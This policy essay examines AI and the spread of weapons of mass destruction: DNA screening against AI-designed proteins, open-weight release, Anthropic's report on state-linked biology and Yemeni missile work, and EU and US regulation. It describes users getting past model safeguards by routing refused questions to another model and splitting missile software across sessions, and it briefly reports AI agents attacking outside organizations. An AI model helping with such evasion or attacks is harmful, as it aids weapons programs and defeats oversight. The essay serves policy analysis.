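Comparing sequences works well for natural genes, because dangerous genes of the same family usually resemble one another. AI design tools weaken this method, because they can propose a protein that should do the same job but has a noticeably different sequence. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports a test of this problem. The team, led from Microsoft, used AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer, producing tens of thousands of variants, and screening programs missed many of them.

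The researchers treated the result like a security flaw in software. They told screening companies and officials before publishing and helped develop an update. The updated programs caught, on average, about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked.

A company can get more out of imperfect screening software by reviewing all of a customer's orders once the software flags one. If the software had a 3% chance of missing each dangerous design, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all five of a customer's designs would be about 1 in 41 million (0.03⁵). In practice the misses are probably related, because one method may produce all five designs, but reviewing the whole account would still catch more than judging each order separately.

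This case is also the best example of a finding that was useful after release. The design tools were already public and nobody could recall them, so the researchers fixed the screening instead.

### Screening law in the United States, the EU and the UK

Screening synthetic DNA orders protects much less if some companies skip it, and the law is uneven. A 2024 US policy told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to revise or replace it. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026, NTI reports. By November the government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire. The value of such rules depends on whether they bind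 every seller or only those that serve federally funded laboratories, and on whether anyone tests the companies' screening software.

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve the text before it becomes law. Britain's October 2024 guidance asks companies to check orders and customers but does not legally require it. No binding requirement appears to have taken effect in Britain or across the EU by November 2026.

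DNA screening does not cover chemical weapons, radiological weapons or germs taken from nature. The closest equivalents are control of precursor chemicals for chemical weapons and physical protection of radioactive sources for radiological weapons.

RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times, and recommends combining restricted access, precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response. In an invented example, refusals, user monitoring and DNA screening each independently stop 80% of dangerous attempts, so together they let through 0.8% (0.2³). If someone runs an altered open-weight model on a private computer, refusals and monitoring no longer apply. Screening then becomes far more important, but on its own it lets through 20% of attempts, 25 times as many as the three safeguards together.

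### The case for open release

Access to a model's weights lets users remove its refusals, but it also lets researchers study the model closely. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without getting Z.ai's consent or relying on the company's account of it. Reflection AI argues that open weights help outsiders find weaknesses and that they spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies.

Defenders may also need models they can run themselves. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fend off the attack when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. A laboratory working on a dangerous virus might need such models too, because a closed model's filter could refuse its questions and confidentiality rules could forbid it to send data to a foreign company.

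The argument about poorer states is probably the strongest. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, and that the cost of building the best models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Even at the lower rate, the cost rises eightfold in three years. Most governments will never be able to train such a model, so a free download is their best protection against another order like the one in June. The NPT protects a similar interest by recognizing its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology. Many poorer states would object to a nonproliferation policy for AI that offered them only restrictions.

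These benefits justify releasing most models, but they don't require a developer to release one that has failed a test for serious CBRN uplift. Researchers could study that model under supervision, and most hospitals and universities would do nearly as well with a less dangerous one.

### Whether safeguards-style governance can survive

*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) argues that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is not enough now that models such as DeepSeek's are cheap and downloadable. Once a person has a local copy, nobody can detect misuse, enforce refusals or verify what the model is for.

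One proposal is to treat CBRN risk like pollution. Developers and users would pay a tax based on a model's assessed potential to contribute to CBRN weapons, and governments would spend the money on monitoring and counterproliferation. Companies could offset part of the tax by building tools for inspectors or export-control officers. Responsible developers would get tax credits and easier trade in chips, while countries that neglected the risk would face tariffs.

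Pan and Cheng are right that monitoring ends once someone has a private copy, but their tax would be difficult to apply to the models that worry them most. Z.ai charges nothing for a download, and a foreign government would struggle to tax the company or its anonymous users. The tax rate would also depend on measuring CBRN risk, which they concede may not be possible to do precisely. Pollution is a poor comparison in one respect, because a useful tool for inspectors does not make up for weights that help someone start an epidemic in the way that removing a ton of carbon makes up for emitting one elsewhere. The trade incentives are more promising, because developers need chips and governments can stop chips at a border.

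The comparison with nuclear safeguards is less discouraging than Pan and Cheng suggest, because nuclear inspectors account for material rather than knowledge, and a weapons builder with an open-weight model still needs the material. The closest biological equivalent is screening orders for synthetic DNA, but no international inspectorate checks whether DNA synthesis companies do it.

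## State-linked weapons research found on a commercial AI service

The developer of a closed model can see how people use it, unlike the developer of a downloaded one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research and six of work related to conventional weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons.

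### How Anthropic found the cases

In one biology case, a classifier blocked a request, and staff then looked at where the request came from and who else used the same route. Anthropic found most of the conventional weapons cases through its own investigations into suspected weapons work. It banned the accounts it could link to each case, adjusted its safeguards, and told governments or other companies when it thought that was appropriate.

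Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample. None of the weapons cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

The closest thing to a count comes from a review of 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions, in which staff found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, overstates the finding by describing all 35 as potentially concerning.

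### The virus grant and four other biology cases

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more harmful. Such gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, can also lead to better vaccines and treatments.

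The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found this worrying enough to investigate, although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform gave them access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and its developer arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude refused.

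Anthropic banned the accounts and informed government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. The safeguards had stopped Claude from helping to plan the chikungunya research, but Claude later helped edit material from it. Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The other four cases were less clear:

- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to two older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged the uplift limited, mostly routine help with data analysis and study design.
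- A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It concerned genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifier allowed the work.
- A researcher in a state-supported program built a catalog of venom toxins and a tool for designing new molecules from them. The goal was new medicines, but the same tool could produce harmful compounds.
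- Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national program, and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

The classifier let most of the toxin work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were trained scientists working on new molecules.

Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", as Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, told Volz that they showed "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, but Anthropic had not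 established that.

Some virologists see little to worry about. Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research considers many, if not all, of the experiments basic biology, according to the Greek Dnews article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He notes that researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature. Wain-Hobson replies in *Anthropic Park 2* that the people in all five cases tried to hide their identities and get around safeguards, which conscientious researchers would not do.

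The researcher's concealment is weaker evidence than Wain-Hobson suggests. Scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude must hide their location to use it for anything, including cancer research. The request to keep the toxins' identities vague is more suspicious because it did not help the researcher get access, though the researcher may have been protecting unpublished work. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar whom Wain-Hobson quotes, would also want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, who funded the work, and whether the country has an active weapons program. An AI company can find out some of this, but far less than an intelligence agency can.

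### Missile software from Yemen

The six conventional cases are easier to interpret, since few people write missile guidance software for medical reasons.

| Users' location | What they used Claude for | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance and control software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| China | An anti-torpedo system for the navy | A proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the software |
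| China | Software for jamming radars and suppressing air defenses | Twelve versions, with a scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
| China | Research on directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |
| Russia | A swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Russia | Buying dual-use goods for government and defense customers | Price requests, tenders and shipping correspondence |

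None of these users was building a CBRN weapon. The Yemeni case still matters for nonproliferation because missiles can deliver such weapons, which is partly why governments control missile technology.

The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Anthropic did not name the group, but The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot* identifies it as the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of the north.

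The users ran several copies of Claude at once in place of a team of software engineers. One wrote code, one did research and one reviewed the code. Safeguards blocked many of the users' requests but not all. The users hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed it. When the rocket test apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

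Novices in the biology trial gained little from this kind of diagnosis. Engineers who can collect flight data and recognize a poor suggestion might gain more, but Anthropic did not report whether Claude found the fault.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, the supplier group for missiles, uses 300 km as its main range threshold. Its members apply their strictest policy to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least that far, and they also control systems with the same range and a smaller payload. A missile that met the Yemeni group's goal would fly nearly seven times the 300 km threshold, but the goal is only a statement of intent, and the rocket the group tested was a different weapon. The Houthis have fired missiles at Israel, more than 1,600 km away, since 2023, and UN experts have traced much of their arsenal to Iran. If the group is part of the Houthis, the software matters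 less for reaching new targets than for building missiles with less help from abroad.

The regime's list covers software and technical data as well as hardware, but the case shows that much can fall outside it. The group adapted an open-source autopilot, and the list exempts public-domain software. For the guided rocket, it used a flight computer of the kind found in phones. Claude contributed the work of fitting these ordinary parts together.

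US end-use controls fit better, because they cover unlisted items for missiles with a range of 300 km or more in certain countries, including Yemen. But they depend on what the exporter knows, and Anthropic presumably did not know about the missiles until its staff investigated. Resolution 1540 is less useful, because it covers only missiles specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

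Banning the accounts did not undo the help. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

### What records of use add to tests

Anthropic's biology users were working scientists, unlike the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial. Some had access to dangerous viruses, and most had state support or links to state institutions. They asked for help with grant applications, data analysis and molecular design, which tests of novices do not measure. Many already had the manual skill that the novices lacked, so the main reason for doubting uplift in the trial does not apply to them.

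Usage records also give a minimum for how many capable people try. Anthropic could estimate how many cases it missed by having two teams independently search the same month's records. Suppose the first team finds 35 cases and the second finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The second team has found 43% of the first team's cases. If it found the same share of all cases, the total is about 70 (35 × 30 / 15). The true number would be higher if the most careful users escaped both teams.

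Such records cannot provide a comparison group. The virologist Marc Eloit, quoted by Wain-Hobson, said researchers could have managed every example he had seen without AI, though he thought AI put the methods within more people's reach. Anthropic's estimates of uplift are judgments about its own product. Its sweep also covered only institutions of adversarial states, so it provides no evidence about similar research in the United States or allied countries.

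Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people read the cases. Ortutay (2026) noted in the Associated Press account, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The findings also support its case for trusted-user programs and make its classifiers look effective. But Anthropic also disclosed that a banned operator returned within days, that Claude wrote much of the code for sending refused questions elsewhere, and that some missile requests got through. These admissions are more credible than the company's praise for its safeguards because they don't help it commercially.

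There is little outside evidence for the findings. Weber and the microbiologist Susan Monarez read them before publication, but Volz does not report that either examined the underlying conversations. According to Wain-Hobson, Google told the BBC that someone had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons. At least one other company has therefore seen an attempt, though a person who asks so openly is probably less capable than a funded virologist.

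### Existing duties to report

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objects that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist. The news site Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar similarly objected to relying on companies to block weapons work by choice. Gounder's claim about legal guardrails is slightly overstated, since US export law forbids Americans to knowingly support foreign chemical, biological and missile programs. But she is right about the larger gap, because that law does not require companies to look for users working on such programs or to report those they find.

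Other industries have such duties. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury and may not tell the customer. The law protects them from being sued over a report. EU law requires sellers of certain ingredients for explosives to report suspicious orders, including those they refuse, within 24 hours. An EU exporter that knows an unlisted dual-use item is meant for a CBRN weapon must notify its government. US exporters must resolve warning signs about a buyer before shipping, but generally don't have to report an order they turn down.

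No equivalent duty to report appears to cover AI customers suspected of weapons work. General AI laws require reports of serious incidents, but a blocked request would rarely qualify. Anthropic promised the Commerce Department in June to report malicious activity, but that promise binds only one company and its terms are vague. Companies can also voluntarily share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum or report suspicions to the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction.

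### Banning accounts or reporting them

A ban is quick and needs no proof of intent. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it never had to decide whether their work was dangerous. However, a ban works only on the company's own service, and the company can no longer see what users do once they leave it. The chikungunya platform already had another model to fall back on, and banned users can also turn to open-weight models.

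A report could reach officials who can act against the rest of the program. They could compare it with intelligence on the institute, warn other AI companies, or watch for equipment purchases. In the Russian procurement case, the user sought European goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and wrote briefings that described the aim as evading trade controls. Export officers could use those details to stop a shipment, whereas a ban leaves the buyer free to continue without Claude.

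Privacy is the most serious objection. Conversations with a chatbot may contain unpublished research or a patient's history, while a bank's report contains names and payments. A law that forced companies to search all conversations might also make them agents of the government under the US Constitution, and courts could then require a warrant. Congress avoided this problem with child sexual abuse material by requiring online services to report what they find but not to search for it. The same approach would suit the reporting of weapons work, but like the end-use controls, it would give companies a reason not to look. Regulators could reduce that incentive by allowing companies to offer advanced biology or weapons-related engineering only if they monitor its use. Customers who didn't want to be monitored could choose to do without those capabilities.

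A broad duty to report would lead to many false accusations. If only one of the 35 research efforts belonged to a weapons program, reporting all of them would put 34 innocent teams in a government file. Banks send the US Treasury more than four million reports a year, partly because regulators punish a missed report more severely than a needless one. A wrongly named scientist might lose a visa or a grant without learning why. One academic quoted by Wain-Hobson already worries that companies can decide which research is dangerous and "just shut it down".

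A narrower duty would apply only when work that could add seriously to a weapon coincides with evidence about the user, such as a stated military purpose or a concealed military employer. The Yemeni missile work clearly meets both conditions, and the chikungunya proposal meets them because of the institute. The orthopoxvirus application does not meet them on the facts Anthropic published, and neither do most of the 35 efforts. The redesigned toxins are a borderline case, which an outside reviewer with a security clearance should decide before any name reaches an investigator. Agencies should delete reports that don't help an investigation, and publish how many they receive and how many prove useful.

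Companies would still need to cut off the user in most cases. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can follow the money, but a user with an open Claude account would keep getting engineering help. Any similar delay in closing the account should therefore be short and should not apply to weapons software.

### Checking who the customer is

Reporting deals with users after they have received some help. Screening users beforehand could prevent that help and would spare lawful scientists from blanket refusals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it could not reliably tell dangerous research from ordinary work. Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to tools this capable. RAND researchers favor tiered access, in which only legitimate scientists can use the data most open to misuse, according to Axios' *A roadmap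 for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

Checking the account holder would not have been enough in Anthropic's cases. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, just as the Russian buyer's orders were meant to go through trading companies. Exporters deal with this by asking for a statement from the final user, and AI companies could require their resellers to do the same. The chikungunya platform used a service under which, by contract, the developer keeps no record of the customer's conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons for such contracts, but without records a developer cannot later investigate advanced biology work.

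Even a perfect identity check confirms only who someone is. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they would have passed an honest interview about their intentions. A screening program therefore has to assess the institution and its funding as well as the scientist, and it should apply the same test to military laboratories in allied countries.

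## The EU AI Act: developers obliged to assess weapons risk

Anthropic chose to look for weapons research among its users and to publish what it found. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires developers of highly capable models to assess whether those models could help people build weapons. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce it through its AI Office.

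### Which models the duty covers

The strictest rules apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely, for example by harming public health or security. The articles on these models do not name any weapon, but the European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the preamble, mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the ways a model might lower barriers to developing weapons. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own.

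According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, says the developer may then argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk.

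The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in the repealed American rule on model weights. The cluster of 20,000 chips described earlier would reach it in about two weeks. The low threshold is reasonable because crossing it triggers an assessment, not a license requirement.

The Act's main omission, like that of the American order on hacking tests, is specialized biological design tools. They usually can't write prose or draw pictures, so they would not count as general-purpose. Models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This group includes OpenAI's o3, despite its strong results in virology.

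### From the risk assessment to the safety report

Article 55 requires developers to test these models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

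According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Its definition of CBRN risk covers models that significantly lower the barriers for would-be attackers or significantly increase the harm an attacker could do, so it includes help for experts as well as novices. But the Code does not quantify "significantly", a weakness it shares with the companies' own capability thresholds.

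The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarizes the commitments. Applied to chemical weapons, they work roughly like this:

1. The developer writes scenarios of how someone might use the model to make or use a chemical weapon.
2. It tests the model, gathers other evidence and estimates the risk.
3. It compares the estimate with acceptance criteria that it has set for itself, and decides whether to go ahead.
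4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
5. Before putting the model on the market, it describes the assessment and the safeguards in a Model Report for the AI Office.
6. After release it monitors the model, updates the report and notifies the AI Office of serious incidents.

The Code also requires developers to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal for chemical and nuclear weapons, because few people outside government have both the expertise and the clearance to test models for these risks.

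Incident reports are of limited use for nonproliferation because the Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already resulted, such as a death or serious damage to health, property or infrastructure. A test showing that a model could help with a nerve agent does not qualify, nor does a user's blocked request for such help. The AI Office therefore depends mainly on the Model Report to learn of a danger before it causes harm.

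### Signatories and holdouts

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers weapons. Meta refused to sign because it considers the Code a brake on innovation, Euronews (2025) reported. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (which developed Kimi K3) and Z.ai (which developed GLM-5.2) are not on the list either, so they have made no commitment under the Code to assess CBRN risk.

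Any developer that offers a covered model in the EU is subject to the Act. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. Open-source models are exempt from some paperwork only if they pose no systemic risk. However, people who alter somebody else's model take on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.2 takes very little computing power, so someone who did it would almost certainly have no duties to the AI Office.

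The Code does not require signatories to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than an open-weight model, which anyone can download. This exemption makes sense when the open-weight model is better at everything, because a thief would gain nothing. It is a weak point for weapons risk because a model that is worse overall may still be better at chemistry, so the models should be compared subject by subject.

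### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers become harsher in stages, and each has its own legal condition.

| Power | Condition |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Test the model | The documents are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require safeguards | A test has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
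| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Keep the model off the market temporarily | The case is urgent, serious damage is possible, and the developer appears to have broken the Act |
| Fine the developer | It broke the rules intentionally or through negligence |

The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it tests a model. The Office can get much broader access than CAISSI can insist on. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include the weights, the source code and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs so that the company can't see which questions the evaluators ask. This is valuable in a weapons test because the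 questions may reveal what officials fear.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission needs a test result before it can require safeguards, but the article sets no such condition for withdrawing the model, which is a harsher step. This could save weeks in an emergency. It also means that a company could lose its European market on evidence as thin as Commerce's in June, although the Act allows it to challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

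The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any developer with turnover of €500 million or less. A company with turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while a small laboratory that gives its weights away could pay at most €15 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access, ignoring a requested measure or supplying misleading information. When setting a fine, it must take into account the developer's commitments under the Code.

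### The first requests for information

The European Commission prefers to start with informal technical dialogues with developers, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It says it may use its formal powers where these dialogues fall short.

The AI Office used the first of those powers within weeks. It sent formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's law firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he probably had better access to the documents. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more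 than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The main concern was hacking, after both companies admitted that their models had attacked outside organizations during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the risks were then mostly in cybersecurity and called biological weapons a more serious future danger. The published accounts do not show that the AI Office asked about any particular model's CBRN abilities.

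On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have fined any model developer, found one in breach or recalled a model.

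### A chemical finding on its way through the system

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the Code tests a new closed model. Trained chemists plan a simulated weapons project, and specialists judge the plans. Without the model, 10% of the plans would work; with an unrestricted version, 40% would. The company adds a classifier and repeats the test, and the figure falls to 12%. It decides the remaining risk is acceptable.

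The company's own staff learn of this first. The Code requires the company to divide responsibility for such risks among people who oversee them, own them, monitor them and provide assurance, which is a check on the other three roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that this duty needs more clarification than the related duties to provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The duty matters here because someone must be able to tell the head of the product that 12% is too high.

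The AI Office learns of the finding from the Model Report, which the company may not submit until the model goes on sale. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model. If officials doubt the classifier, they can open a dialogue with the company, request the test records, consult the AI Board and test the unrestricted version. They would need chemists who know about weapons, and could appoint outside experts. The implementing regulation tells the Commission to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This is a good rule, but it will shorten an already short list of candidates.

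If the AI Office's testers easily defeat the classifier, the Commission can demand better safeguards or have the model withdrawn. The company could shut off European customers within hours, as Anthropic did for all its customers in June. An emergency ban is less certain because it requires an apparent breach of the Act, and a company that tested carefully and reported honestly but misjudged the result may not have committed one.

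The Commission still cannot stop the company from selling the model outside the EU, where a chemist who wants to misuse it may be. A recall would also do little if the model had open weights. The Act does not require the AI Office to tell CAISSI about the finding, which may also never reach the officials in Europe who work on weapons.

### Export authorities and national security

Regulation 2021/821 governs dual-use exports from all 27 EU member states, but each government issues its own licenses. The regulation already treats sending software or technology abroad electronically as an export, but its common control list does not appear to include AI model weights. An authority can still require a license for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for a CBRN weapon. This power is the closest European equivalent to an is-informed letter, but it depends on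 the intended use, so a finding about a model's abilities would not be enough. A member state may also control unlisted items for reasons of public security, and such a finding could be the main evidence for doing so.

European export officials would have little to license in the case of the American company's closed model, because the weights never leave a European server. The gap matters more for a developer such as Mistral, in France. If the AI Office found that one of Mistral's models gave serious help with chemical weapons, French export officials would want to know before the company sent the weights to a customer abroad. Under Article 55, developers report incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities. The Act uses "national competent authorities" to mean the bodies that supervise AI rules, which do not normally include export licensing offices.

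The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets but do not forbid authorities to exchange warnings. The AI Office could therefore tell the French officials, though it has no clear duty to do so. Fixing this would not require a new institution, because the Commission already chairs a coordination group of the national export authorities, and the AI Office could brief that group whenever a model fails a CBRN test.

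The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and it leaves national security to the member states. A commercial chatbot remains covered even if an army also uses it. A system built only for a defense ministry is exempt, although its weights could be as dangerous as any others if stolen. The exclusion also affects the quality of the tests, because national governments hold the secret knowledge of chemical and nuclear weapons and the Act gives the AI Office no right to it. The Commission can demand a model's source code from a company in California, but it cannot require a weapons laboratory in France to provide the information needed to check the model's answers.

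### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires the largest developers to address weapons risk. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk", which includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and the role outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

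The California law excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Like US export law, which has a similar exclusion, it therefore does not cover any uplift from published material. The state also has no power to test a model or take it off the market, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has a frontier-model measure, SB 315. No federal statute yet requires developers to assess weapons risk before release, and the FRONTIER Act is only a bill. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws, which could reduce developers' existing duties.

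### Developers as their own graders

The obvious objection to all these laws is that the developer designs the assessment, carries it out and decides what result is acceptable. Under the EU's Code, it also chooses the outside evaluators, who may hope to be hired again. A company can get a favorable result without lying, by testing with amateurs when trained teams are the bigger worry, or by giving up a little early on attempts to get past the safeguards.

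Defenders of the system reply that auditors and penalties change what companies report. Evidence from pollution auditing supports them, provided that companies don't choose or pay their own auditors and somebody checks the auditors' work. In Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment. For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing alone had done little, since every factory already had an auditor before the experiment.

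The Code's outside evaluations are closer to the old arrangement in Gujarat, and the Commission's own tests to the new one. Uplift is harder to measure than pollution, so rechecking AI evaluations would be less exact, but the incentives are similar.

Fines alone may not deter a company from hiding a bad result. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, so with a 10% chance of discovery the expected fine is €60 million. The company takes in about €55 million a day, so a two-day delay would cost it more in revenue. Losing the European market is a much stronger threat, though the Commission will be reluctant to carry it out against a product that millions of people use.

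The chance of discovery is therefore the easiest part to improve. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and its new test environments will let it repeat developers' work. Each year it could pick a few Model Reports at random and rerun their chemistry and biology tests with evaluators it chose and paid. Developers would have a good reason to test their models properly the first time, because they would not know which report would be picked next.

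## The weapons treaties and supplier groups

The EU's AI Office can order a developer to hand over a model for testing. No international weapons body has that power, although some employ people who know far more about chemical or nuclear weapons than the staff of most AI companies do.

Proposals to give these bodies a larger role often combine two ideas. One is to control the weapons that AI may help someone build. The treaties already do that, because they ban a nerve agent whether or not AI helped design it. The other is to control AI itself as if it were a weapon, by limiting who may train, hold or export a model. No weapons treaty does this, so governments would have to add models to their export lists or negotiate a new agreement.

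To assess a model, a body needs legal authority, specialists, access to the model and a way to keep dangerous results secret.

| Body | Authority over AI models | Specialists | Access to closed models | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | None; inspects for chemical weapons | Chemists and inspectors; needs more AI staff | If the developer agrees | Strict rules, but 193 member states |
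| Biological Weapons Convention | None | A few officials in a support unit | If the developer agrees | No system for weapons secrets |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None; inspects nuclear material | Nuclear inspectors and analysts | If the developer agrees | Protects inspection data; most staff may not see weapons designs |
| Resolution 1540 committee | None; follows how states carry out the resolution | A small group of experts | None | Works largely from states' own reports |
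| Supplier groups | Can list a model if every member agrees | Members' own officials | Through a member government | Members exchange confidential information |

### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The OPCW has studied AI in the most detail. Its director-general set up a working group under the Scientific Advisory Board, and the group's 15 members, from 14 countries, studied AI throughout 2025. In March the group published OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which makes 16 recommendations. The EU and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted one of the meetings. Shampaine's *Emerging Technology*, a statement she made as US ambassador to the OPCW, praises the group's discussions as comprehensive.

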